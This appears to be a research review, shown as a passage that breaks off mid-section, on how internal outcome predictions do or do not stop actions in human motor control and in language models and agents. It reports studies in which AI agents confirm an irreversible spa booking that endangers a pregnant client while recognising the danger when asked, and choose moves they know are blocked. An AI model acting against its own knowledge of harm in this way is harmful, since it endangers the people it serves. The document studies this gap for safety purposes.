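# Internal outcome prediction as a brake on harmful actions in brains and neural networks

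## What it means for a prediction to stop an action

An outcome prediction is an internal signal, present before an action is complete, that carries information about the action's outcome. Both brains and artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chat assistants, have such signals. The signal sometimes stops or changes the action, but often the action goes ahead unchanged even though the system already had information that it would fail, break a rule or hurt someone.

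People adjust their reaching movements to avoid hitting nearby objects. Kangur, Billino and Hesse (2017), in *Keeping Safe*, asked 28 people to grasp a wooden cylinder while a glass stood 10 cm to the left or right of the straight path. The hand's position as it passed the glass differed by about 23 mm depending on the side. People also moved slightly more slowly past a fragile martini glass than past a sturdier lager glass, though they kept no further away from it. People can also correct a movement already under way. Crowe, Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *Online updating of obstacle positions when intercepting a virtual target*, had people slide a finger through a gap between two circles on a screen to hit a moving target. The target jumped while the finger was moving, and in half the trials the gap changed width at the same time. People told to avoid the circles followed the jump less strongly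 when the gap narrowed than when it widened. Those told that the circles were irrelevant followed it equally in both cases. Both groups saw the same motion on the screen, so the difference must come from what touching a circle would mean. Neither experiment recorded a prediction directly, but people would move this way if a forecast of the collision were shaping the movement.

The other case is a software assistant told to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. The client's record, on another page, says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning. The assistant reads both, fills in the form and reaches a final confirmation that it cannot undo. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) included this task in their *SEAM* test set and found that many agents confirm such bookings, although they flag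 the danger when asked about the same pages. This is called a knowing–doing gap, in which the system shows the right judgment when asked, or when researchers read it from the system's internal activity, but acts against it.

The hand has a brake that the assistant seems to lack. A brake is any process that uses a predicted outcome to cancel or change an action before it takes effect.

### Forward models and the commitment point

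Neuroscientists usually explain how the brain anticipates the result of a hand movement by a forward model, a process that predicts the result from the current state and the motor command. According to *The Forward Model* (Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea, 2021), the brain copies the motor command while preparing a voluntary movement and sends this efference copy to areas that predict what the movement will feel and look like. Once the movement is under way, a comparator compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and any mismatch is a prediction error. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, receives both the command and the feedback, which makes it a good candidate for the comparator. Sensory feedback is slow, and *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch* states that such predictions make up for neural delays and allow the brain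 to correct motor errors in advance.

A brake has to compare the predicted outcome with what the person wants before feedback arrives. A prediction error is not enough, because it arises only when the actual outcome differs from the prediction. If a man correctly predicts that his elbow will hit a glass, and it does, there is no prediction error, even if he wanted to avoid hitting it.

The term "forward model" also has different meanings in different fields. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, point out that in work on insects it means a filter that turns a desired change of state into an expected sensor reading, which the nervous system then subtracts from the actual reading. In work on the cerebellum it usually means a model of how the body moves. An insect can have such a filter without foreseeing the consequences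 of its decisions.

The commitment point is the moment after which an action can no longer be cancelled, or is very unlikely to change. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reviews an experiment in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues placed this point about 200 ms before the start of a self-initiated movement. *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of about 130 ms. The point probably varies between trials, and it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed. Some movements can still be corrected after it is too late to cancel them. A moving hand can begin to adjust about 100 ms after a change, so a prediction that comes too late to prevent a reach may still steer the hand around the glass, whereas a click on "confirm" can't be corrected once it is made.

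### How a language model produces output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One widely used model splits "Colosseum" into four. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model processes these tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. At each layer, a position can draw only on the vectors at its own and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the output token comes from that distribution. To produce another token, the software appends the new one to the text and runs the model again.

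Each run therefore produces one token, which is part of the input from then on. The model can later write that its last statement was wrong, but it cannot delete the statement. Later tokens also do not change the internal states at earlier positions, because those positions have no access to them.

"Before output" can mean three different things in such a system. Within the computation of a single token, it means before the last layer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated how probable the eventual answer already was at each layer by applying the model's final step there. The probability was close to chance in the early layers, rose through the middle and often climbed sharply near the end. If a warning forms only in the late layers, little computation remains for it to affect that token. The warning may still concern output much further ahead. *Committed Before Reasoning*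 (2026) summarises evidence that models select a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it.

Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and for them "before output" means before the answer appears. The time available to stop an answer is shorter than the length of the reasoning suggests. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. In most traces, one sentence accounted for most of the gain in confidence, and the answer then stayed the same as the reasoning continued. On average this happened around the middle of the text, but one model often settled after 13 to 23% of it and another only after 43 to 68%. They had excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so these figures describe cases in which reasoning made a difference.

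A model that has settled on an answer can still change it. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the text after the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, but when they altered half of them, it stayed the same in 72%. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a model moving through a simple grid of cells settled more gradually. Its preferred move changed six times on average before stabilising, typically about halfway through the reasoning. By contrast, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases read a model's decision to use a tool from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning.

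The last meaning of "before output" concerns agents, language models that act through tools such as a mail program or a web browser. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, other code carries out the request, and the result comes back as new input. A developer can therefore place a check after the model's output is complete and before the action takes effect. But when Anthropic's own servers run the tool, as they do for web search, the tool has usually finished running before the developer's program receives the request, so the developer can't check the request first.

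### Reading and changing internal activity

A generator produces an answer, and a verifier judges a proposed answer. One model can do both, and it often verifies better than it generates, a difference called the generator–verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that is more accurate on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" The gap is only suggestive evidence that a model makes a prediction it doesn't use, because the verifier works in a separate run and sees the finished answer. The same information may have been absent while the model was generating.

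To find out what information a network held at a given moment, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the information from the network's internal activity. Information is decodable if a probe can read it, but the network uses it only if changing it changes what the network does. Researchers test for use by steering or patching. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activity while the network runs, without changing its parameters. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a common way to find the direction is to contrast the average activity on two groups of examples. Patching replaces part of the activity with a copy from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If copying activity from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model place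 the Colosseum in Paris, that activity was enough to produce the answer.

Decodable information varies a good deal in how much it controls behaviour. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read a model's decision to use a tool with high confidence, but steering along the direction they used to read it reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

### Four requirements for a working brake

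A prediction can stop an action only if it meets four requirements, and readers can ask of any study in this field whether it shows that the prediction meets each one.

1. Is the prediction present? Asking the system afterwards is weak evidence, because the question may set off a computation that never took place during the action. A recording or a probe reading from before the action counts for more.
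2. Is it about the coming action? A signal may follow the difficulty of the task, or a general doubt, or an alarming word. If "pregnant" raises an alarm whatever the temperature of the water, the alarm is not a prediction about this booking. A good test includes a twin case, such as a tub at 32 °C, in which the signal should stay low.
3. Does it arrive in time? The deadline is the commitment point, which can fall well before the visible action.
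4. Is it connected to action selection strongly enough to win? The prediction competes with whatever else favours the action, such as habit or an instruction to finish the task. Only an intervention on the signal can settle how much it weighs.

Okcu and colleagues note that different internal failures can produce similar behaviour and need different repairs. More knowledge will not help an agent whose prediction is accurate but does not influence its choice. In three cases they describe, their model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but still chose that direction. The reports came from separate runs, so the cases do not establish whether the information was present when the model chose, though they suggest that it was present and did not affect the choice.

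### Invalid actions and harmful actions

Action validity is whether an action is allowed or workable in its situation, such as whether a move is legal, a question has an answer, or a booking is safe. This broad definition covers two faults that need separate treatment. An action is invalid if the rules forbid it or the situation makes it impossible, and harmful if it leaves someone worse off.

Illegal moves in the board game Othello are invalid but harm no one. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from 20 million games of random legal play. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps no line of the opponent's discs, and moving out of turn. Probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from one another. Walking into a wall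 is also harmless, since the agent just stays where it is. The spa booking does cause harm, even though the site accepts the form and every step works.

Many studies measure invalid actions because exact rules make them easy to score. People then cite the results in arguments about harmful actions, but that inference needs separate evidence. OthelloGPT was trained only on legal games, so illegal moves are also unusual, and a probe may be detecting the unusualness. A harmful booking can look like any other booking, and to recognize the harm, the system has to combine a fact about a particular person with a fact about the tub. Studies of invalid actions are still informative about timing and connection, because they can show whether a warning inside this type of network can reach the output at all.

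Even within Othello, the result is more about detection than prediction. Besides the probes, Cao and colleagues built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It gives an illegal move a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but it scores a move partly by the network's activity on the moves that follow, so the illegal move has already been played. The researchers leave the question of cause to future work.

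### What the comparison between brains and networks can support

A reaching hand and a booking agent pose the same control problem, because in both cases information about a result has to affect the action before the result occurs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains why it is useful to describe systems at the level of the problem they have to solve. For example, the aerodynamic principles that flight must obey help explain birds. Systems that solve the same problem can still work differently, since an aeroplane obeys the same principles without flapping its wings.

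*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes, about comparisons of behaviour, that two systems can produce similar outputs through different internal computations. Similar internal activity doesn't show that the computations are the same either. Language models' activity often correlates with recordings from human brains, and *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) treats this as evidence of functional similarity, not of a shared mechanism.

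Brains and language models also differ in how they learn and in when they receive a record of their own output. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, stress that animals learn what their actions bring about by acting, whereas language models learn mostly from text that other people selected. The brain's efference copy feeds a forecast while the movement is still being prepared, but a language model receives its token back as input only after emitting it. Pezzulo and colleagues say that no one yet knows which features of biological prediction are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution.

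## Theory: when a prediction can change an action in time

Researchers have described several parts of this shared control problem with equations. Theories of movement describe how a system can predict a result before feedback arrives, and theories of stopping describe how early a warning has to come. Research on confidence examines when a system can detect errors in its own choices, and research on language models measures how much a model gains by checking its answers.

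### Predicting the state of the hand

Sensory feedback reaches the brain late. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, cite estimates that people need about 100 to 300 ms to correct a movement using visual feedback. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm in 100 ms, so feedback that is 100 ms old shows the hand 10 cm behind its true position.

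*Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how a movement swings back and forth if nothing makes up for the feedback delay. The controller keeps pushing the hand after it has reached the target, because the feedback still shows it short of the target. The hand overshoots, and the controller then pulls it back for too long as well. According to Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, this instability sets in when the delay is about as long as the controlled system's own response time. Fast reaches last only a few hundred milliseconds, so people could not make them smoothly on feedback alone.

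A forward model compensates for the delay by estimating where the hand is now. Suppose that the latest feedback is 100 ms old and shows the hand moving at 1 m/s. Just after that moment, the brain sent a braking command, which took effect at once and slows the hand by 5 m/s². At its old speed, the hand would have moved another 10 cm. Braking reduces this by ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.025 m, or 2.5 cm, so the better estimate is 7.5 cm. The forward model can account for the braking before any feedback about it arrives because it receives the efference copy of the command.

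Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, wrote the whole process as one equation:

rate of change of x̂ = A x̂ + B u + K (y − C x̂)

Here x̂ is the estimated state of the hand, meaning its position and velocity, and u is the force on it. A describes how the hand moves without any force, and B describes how force changes the movement. A x̂ + B u is the forward model. The remaining term uses the senses to correct the estimate. In that term, y is the actual sensory signal, C x̂ is the signal that the estimate implies, and K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the difference between them should shift the estimate. In a version that updates in steps, suppose that the estimate implies a reading of 50 cm, the actual reading is 52 cm and K is 0.25. The new estimate is then 50.5 cm. K should be higher when the senses are more precise relative to the forward model.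 The equation leaves out the feedback delay. To account for it, the system has to compare each delayed reading with what it predicted for that earlier moment.

To test this account, Wolpert and his co-workers had eight people move one hand along a line in the dark until a tone sounded, and then mark where they thought the hand was. People overestimated how far they had moved. The overestimate grew to 0.9 cm for movements of about one second and slowly shrank for longer ones. A simulation that combined a forward model with sensory correction reproduced both the growth and the decline, because errors build up in the prediction until the senses correct them. Simulations that used only the senses or only the motor commands did not. However, the researchers made their forward model overestimate force to match people's known tendency to overestimate distance, so the agreement is partly built in.

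Miall and colleagues disrupted the prediction. Their volunteers moved an arm slowly to the right, without seeing it, until a tone signaled them to point quickly at a target. On half of the trials, magnetic pulses disturbed the cerebellum just after the tone. The pointing movement then started about 5° off course, as if the brain had planned it from a hand position 138 ms out of date. The error reversed when the arm had been moving left and nearly disappeared when it had been still. Pulses over the neck or the motor cortex, and startling clicks, had smaller effects. The disruption shows that the brain uses the predicted state to plan the movement.

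A brake also has to compare the prediction with what the person wants. In the account of Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999), the brain then changes the command to reduce the difference. The simplest controller of this kind is

u = L (x_goal − x̂)

where x_goal is the desired state and L, the feedback gain, sets how strongly each kind of predicted error changes the command. This equation separates two ways in which an accurate prediction can have no effect. If the goal concerns only the fingertip, a forecast that the elbow will hit a glass produces no error at all. If the goal covers the elbow but the corresponding part of L is zero, there is an error, and the command stays the same.

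### The race to stop

A person can correct a reach partway through, but can only make or withhold a key press. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study how people cancel such actions. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, in which a person presses a left or right key to match an arrow. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal such as a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person has to hold back the press.

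In 1984 Logan and Cowan proposed that two processes race. The arrow starts a go process that leads to the key press, and the stop signal starts a stop process. Whichever finishes first decides what happens. Let G be the time the go process takes, D the delay before the stop signal, and S the time the stop process takes. The person stops if

D + S < G

Suppose that the go process takes 400 ms and the stop process 200 ms. If the signal comes at 150 ms, the stop process finishes at 350 ms, in time to prevent the key press. If the signal comes at 250 ms, the stop process finishes at 450 ms, which is 50 ms after the key was pressed. The signal carries the same information and the stop process works equally well in both cases.

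Real go and stop times vary from trial to trial, so the full model gives a probability. Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, write it as

P(respond) = ∫ g(t) · [1 − F(t − D)] dt

where g(t) is how likely the go process is to finish at time t, and F(t − D) is the probability that the stop process has finished by then. For each possible go time, the formula takes the chance that the stop process is still running, and it adds these chances up. If the stop process always takes 200 ms and go times are spread evenly between 300 and 500 ms, a quarter of responses escape at a delay of 150 ms. At a delay of 250 ms, three quarters do.

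A successful stop produces no response that researchers could time, so they use the model to calculate how long the stop process takes. In an example from *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, people fail to stop on half of the trials, the average delay before the stop signal is 100 ms, and half of their ordinary responses take less than 300 ms. The stop process must therefore finish at about 300 ms, which is about 200 ms after the stop signal.

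This calculation assumes that the go and stop processes don't influence each other. On a given trial, the speed of the go process must be unrelated to the speed of the stop process, and the stop signal must not change how long the go process takes. If the assumption holds, responses that people fail to stop should be faster on average than ordinary responses, and *Looking before you leap* reports that they almost always are. But the assumption doesn't always hold. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* reviews evidence that stop signals sometimes alter the go process, especially when people must stop for one signal and ignore another. A hard decision about whether to stop may then compete with the action for the same limited capacity. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption fails.

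In the laboratory, the experimenter supplies the stop signal, but a brake that works by prediction has to produce its own. The theory allows for this, since the abstract of Logan and Cowan's 1984 paper mentions an error during performance as one thing that can start the stop process. D is then the moment when the system predicts trouble. Even so, the prediction may fail to start the stop process. Verbruggen and colleagues point out that people sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, when stopping should be easiest. On those trials the stop process probably never began, which researchers call a trigger failure.

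The commitment point makes the deadline earlier. If nothing can cancel the last 60 ms of a 400 ms response, the stop process has to finish by 340 ms, so a stop at 350 ms, which succeeded without the commitment point, fails. A measured stop time already includes any such period that can't be cancelled, because researchers calculate it from the time of the key press.

A system can also improve its chances of stopping in time by acting more slowly. Logan and colleagues model each process as a build-up of evidence towards a threshold. People respond more slowly when they expect stop signals, which can be explained in the model by a higher threshold for going. If the go process takes 500 ms instead of 400 ms, the later signal in the example also comes in time.

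In a pure race, only the finishing times matter. *Competing basal ganglia pathways determine the difference between stopping and deciding* describes a different mechanism for deciding in advance not to act. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, contain one pathway that promotes an action and another that suppresses it. In this account, the action occurs only if the balance reaches a threshold, so an early warning can still fail if it suppresses the action too weakly. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the drive to act is 10. A suppressing signal of 3 leaves 7, so the action goes ahead even if the signal was there from the start, while a signal of 5 leaves 5, which is below the threshold, and prevents the action.

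The comparison with language models is loose here. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so its deadline does not vary from trial to trial as a human's response time does. An agent that writes out its reasoning can delay its action by producing more text first, as a person can wait before pressing a key.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Being able to stop an action in time helps only if the system can detect that something is wrong with the action. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) works out when a system can tell that it has made a mistake. In its example, a person has to say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Let d be the true direction, −1 for left and +1 for right. The brain receives a noisy signal X, drawn from a bell curve centred on d, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left"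 otherwise. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, given the information available to the process that judges it.

In a first-order model, the judging process has only X, the signal that chose the answer. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, the probability that the movement is to the right is 1 / (1 + e^(−2X)). If the movement is to the left but noise makes X equal to 0.5, the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. If X were 0.05, the answer would be the same, with 52% confidence. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because the person would have answered "left" if X had favoured it. Such a system could refuse to act when it is unsure, but it can never rate the other answer as better.

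A second-order model adds a separate signal, E, for evaluating the choice. X and E both depend on the true direction, but each has some noise of its own. A correlation, ρ, measures how much of their noise they share. Fleming and Daw compare this to one person judging another's decision: the judge has seen the movement for herself, knows what the other person answered, and knows roughly how reliable that person is. The probability of a direction d is then proportional to

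P(d | E) · P(a | E, d)

where a is the answer. The first factor is what the evaluation signal implies about the direction. The second is how likely this answer would have been if that direction were the true one.

Suppose that X is again 0.5, so the person answers "right", but E is −1.5, and that the two signals share no noise and each have a standard deviation of 1. Based on E alone, the chance that "right" is correct is only about 5%. But a person with this much noise answers correctly 84% of the time, so taking the answer into account raises the chance to 21%. This is still well below 50%, so the system can conclude that it has probably made a mistake.

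The evaluation E helps only to the extent that it is independent of X. If ρ is 1 and both signals are equally noisy, E is a copy of X and the system cannot detect errors. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the system detected more errors when E was more precise and, at a given precision, fewer when E was more strongly correlated with X. A second check therefore adds little to a brake if it uses the same information in the same way as the original choice.

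E can draw on the same source of information as the choice. In an intermediate, postdecisional model, the system keeps collecting evidence after it has chosen. If X was 0.5 and a further sample of the same quality is −1.2, the total is −0.7 and confidence in "right" drops to 20%. This explains how people change their minds, but the correction always comes after the choice, so it can act as a brake only if some time remains before the action. Fleming and Daw note that the model may not account for how quickly people detect some errors. Brain recordings show an error signal at about the time of the response, which fits an evaluation running alongside the choice.

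The second-order model also predicts that people judge a decision better after making it, because they can learn about X from their own answer. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment where people decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those who rated it before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments with the same result. The model further predicts lower confidence after a decision, but only one of these two experiments showed this. This is a problem for a brake because some of the information that makes an evaluation accurate comes from the choice itself. To judge an action beforehand, a system needs some other access to what it is about to do, such as an efference copy or a written draft.

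Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the distinction to language models. A model's first-order signal is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. If the model always picks the most probable token, this signal always favors the chosen token over the alternatives, so any evidence that the answer is wrong must come from a different computation. The computation they study takes place after the answer is complete.

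### How much checking is worth

An evaluation can be independent and still be wrong much of the time. For language models, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generator–verifier gap as the improvement that an evaluation makes possible:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, and J(f) is their average quality. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is the model's accuracy. The verifier g, which can be the same model, gives each answer a score û_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight. f[w(û_g)] is the model's distribution of answers after multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest case, answers that score above a threshold get a weight of 1 and the rest get a weight of 0, which discards them.

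Suppose a model produces 100 answers to a question, 50 of them right. Acting as its own verifier, it accepts 80% of the right answers (40) and 40% of the wrong ones (20). Of the 60 accepted answers, 67% are right, against 50% before, so the gap is 17 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, however strict it was, and negative if it accepted wrong answers more often.

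The size of the gap also depends on the generator. If 99 of the 100 answers were right, the same acceptance rates would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which for a single question divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In the first example, the relative gap is a third. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has a gap of zero even with a perfect verifier, because the verifier has no other answer to select. The formula measures how well a model can select among several attempts, whereas an agent about to confirm a booking has made only one.

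The same verifier can still act as a brake on single actions. If the 100 answers were actions, it would stop 30 of the 50 bad ones and let 20 through. It would also block 10 of the 50 good ones, and these errors are not counted in the accuracy of the actions it accepts.

Checking can be easier than producing, and Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between the two. In the factual case, the verifier often chooses between only two words, "true" and "false", while the generator has to find the right sequence among all possible sequences. People may likewise recognise a name they could not recall. Aesthetic gaps concern quality where there is no single right answer. For example, a reader can see that a play is brilliant without being able to write one.

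Computational gaps arise in problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points only requires looking up whether each of its 20 steps follows an existing link. Finding a route by trying every order could require going through about 60 quadrillion possibilities. Better search methods exist, but unless P equals NP, none is fast for every network.

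One might expect that a model which learns to recognise right answers thereby learns to produce them, at least if it uses the same probabilities for both. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that it need not. They studied a way of scoring answers by a language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

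Here x is the question and y the answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it gave before this training, and β is a positive constant. An answer gets a high score if training made it more probable than it was, even if it is still extremely improbable. The model counts as a verifier with margin δ if every right answer scores at least δ higher than every wrong one. The theorem is that a model can meet this standard even though

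π(right answers | x) ≤ π_ref(right answers | x) · e^(δ/β)

Suppose the original model gave right answers a total probability of one in a billion, and δ equals β. The trained model can then rank every right answer above every wrong one and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of producing a right answer.

The theorem shows only that such models can exist, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training could produce one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on descriptions of networks, each with one route that was a Hamiltonian cycle and one that was not. The trained model picked out the correct route for 99.3% of the networks it had not seen, but it generated no correct routes itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

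This result is encouraging for brakes, because a system can reject a wrong action without identifying the right one. However, the verifier in the theorem scores a finished answer, so the action must wait for the score. Razin and colleagues found that verifiers of this kind also rely heavily on an answer's exact wording, so training that raises the score of one answer can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A booking agent with such a verifier might reject one description of the hot tub and accept another.

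### Why a network may not use a prediction it has

Sometimes a network has no prediction of harm, or has an alarm that responds to the wrong feature, so its output has no useful signal to draw on. In the harder case, the network contains an accurate prediction, which a probe can read, but still acts against it. The prediction can come too late, take a form that the output does not use, or be outweighed by other influences.

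A prediction comes too late to change an action if it forms after the choice. It may form in layers after those that determine the token, or only once the answer is complete, like the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues study. If a model confirms a booking and then writes that the tub is too hot, the information about the tub may have been unavailable when the model confirmed the booking, rather than available but unused.

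The form of the prediction matters because the output stage is itself a particular way of reading the network's activity. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, the probabilities of the next token are

softmax(U h)

where h is the final vector of activity and U is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by h gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Take a toy network with two possible outputs, "confirm" with the row (2, 1, 0) and "cancel" with the row (1, 2, 0). Let h be (1, 0, w), where w is large if the booking is dangerous. The scores are 2 and 1 whatever w is, so the network confirms with a probability of 73% in safe and dangerous cases alike. A probe that looks at the third number would detect every danger.

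In real networks, the vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than h has numbers, so few directions in h, if any, have no effect on any token. A warning more plausibly has a small effect, or affects the wrong tokens. It might make "yes" more likely in reply to "Is this dangerous?" but barely change the choice between "confirm" and "cancel". The network would then answer correctly when asked and still make the booking.

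Finally, the output stage may use the prediction, but other influences may outweigh it. Suppose that the instruction to finish the task adds 3 to the score for "confirm", and the warning adds 1 to the score for "cancel". The warning then lowers the probability that the network confirms from 95% to 88%. If the network always chooses the more probable token, the warning changes the choice only when it adds more than 3. A warning that adds 2.9 would leave the choice unchanged, even though the output stage uses it.

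We cannot tell from the theory which of these faults a real system has, because all of them can produce the same behaviour. Human confidence raises a similar problem. People who answer wrongly tend to be less confident when the evidence was strong than when it was weak. Fleming and Daw show that first-order, postdecisional and second-order models all produce this pattern, so it is not evidence that people evaluate their choices separately.

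Interventions can distinguish the possible faults in a network, at least in simple cases. If the warning is too weak, strengthening it should eventually change the action. If the output does not respond to the warning's form, strengthening it in that form should do nothing, but converting it to one the output responds to should help. If the warning comes too late, strengthening it where it first appears cannot affect the action, but inserting a copy earlier might. When a strong artificial signal makes a model cancel an action, this shows that the output can respond to such a signal, but not that the natural one ever had much influence. A system may also have several faults at once, so a warning that is both late and weak would still fail if a researcher corrected only one of them.

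## Experiments on stopping and correcting in healthy people and animals

Researchers can rarely change a signal in a living brain as precisely as they can in an artificial neural network. So to find out what a prediction does, they rely mostly on timing and on tasks in which an automatic response conflicts with the person's goal.

### Signals that come before an error

Pianists slow down slightly before they play a wrong note. In *Nobody Is Perfect* (Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues, 2009), ten blindfolded conservatory students played scale-like patterns from memory with both hands, an octave apart, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). The analysis compared about 62 wrong notes per pianist with about 680 correct ones, and included a wrong note only if the other hand played the right key at the same time. The voltage over the middle of the scalp was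 more negative before wrong notes than before correct ones. The difference was largest about 100 ms before the note sounded, so the pianists can't have been reacting to the sound.

The pianists also played wrong notes late, after an average interval of 407 ms, compared with 367 ms between correct notes. They pressed the wrong keys more slowly, at 59 on a scale from 0 to 127, compared with 64 for ordinary correct notes. When one hand played a wrong note, the other hand was equally late but pressed the correct key at close to the normal speed. Maidhof and colleagues suggest that a forward model predicted the wrong note and that the mismatch with the intended note changed the motor command, probably to avoid the error. On their account, the other hand was late because people find it hard to time two parallel movements separately.

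On this reading, the prediction affected the movement but came too late or was too weak to prevent the error. However, the analysis includes only errors that the pianists made. If the same process prevented other wrong notes, those would count as correct notes, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such a brake succeeds.

The slower keypress alone is weak evidence for a prediction. Maidhof and colleagues object to an earlier study of typists on the grounds that a wrong movement may be weak from the start because the brain activated it only partly. They also argue against other explanations for their own results. If the pianists had misremembered the pattern, both hands should have played the wrong note. If the EEG signal came from motor commands, it should have been stronger on the side of the brain opposite the erring hand. It was not, but only seven pianists made enough errors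 for this comparison. Lapses of attention should have made the voltage less negative, but it became more negative. However, the researchers chose which part of the recording to test after looking at the averaged data, which makes it easier to find a difference.

Conflict is harder to rule out. A pianist may be preparing to play with two fingers at once, and the signal may reflect the competition between them without any information about what either would produce. Many laboratory tasks show people something on a screen that suggests a wrong response. The pianists saw nothing like that, but people can also recall two notes at once. A brake could use a conflict signal to slow the playing, but would need other information to decide which note to drop.

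Throwing makes it easier to separate a prediction from the result, because the ball takes time to arrive. In *Can Stephen Curry really know?* (Maurer, Maurer and colleagues, 2022), 30 people swung a lever to throw a virtual ball around a post at a target, 1,000 times each. After some initial practice, the ball vanished on every second throw as soon as they released it, and they had to call out "hit" or "miss". Someone who hits the target on 80% of throws can be right 80% of the time by always saying "hit", without predicting anything, so the researchers calculated a chance level for each person from their hit rate and pattern of answers. On average, people did better than chance, and the better throwers made more accurate calls. Having to make a call also disturbed the movements of the poorer throwers.

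Researchers have also looked for the prediction in the brain, using similar tasks. Maurer, Maurer and Müller (2015), in *Neural correlates of error prediction in a complex motor task*, analysed EEG recordings from 21 people in a version of the throwing task where the ball stayed visible. The voltage was more negative on misses than on hits, with a sharp peak 250 ms after release, more than half a second before the ball reached the target. A second, longer difference followed, which may have come from watching the ball go off course. Seeing the start of the flight may also have contributed to the sharp peak, but a smaller signal still appeared in a later experiment that hid the ball completely.

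*Accuracy of Motor Error Predictions for Different Sensory Signals* (Joch, Hegele and colleagues, 2018) tested which information the signal depends on. In one session, people watched replays of their own practice throws up to the moment of release. In another, they threw without seeing their arm or the lever, leaving them only the motor command and the feeling of the movement. The signal appeared when they watched the replays but not when they threw without visual feedback.

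This result suggests the signal is about the outcome, since a spectator has no competing movements that could conflict. But it gives little support to the idea that the signal comes from an efference copy, because a spectator sends no command to throw. Joch and colleagues think the forward model gives more weight to vision than to the feeling of the movement when the target is visual. The study had fewer than 20 participants, so it could also have missed a weak signal in the other session.

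These predictions all appeared after the ball had left the hand, so they could not have acted as a brake on the throw. A player can still use them to learn or to start running for the rebound.

### Corrections that people cannot suppress

A prediction can also be closely connected to a movement and still work against the person's intention. Pisella and colleagues (2000), in *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex*, asked people to point quickly at a green dot on a screen. On a fifth of the trials, the dot jumped sideways just as the finger started moving. When this happened, one group of six had to follow the dot to its new position, and another group of six had to stop the movement in mid-air.

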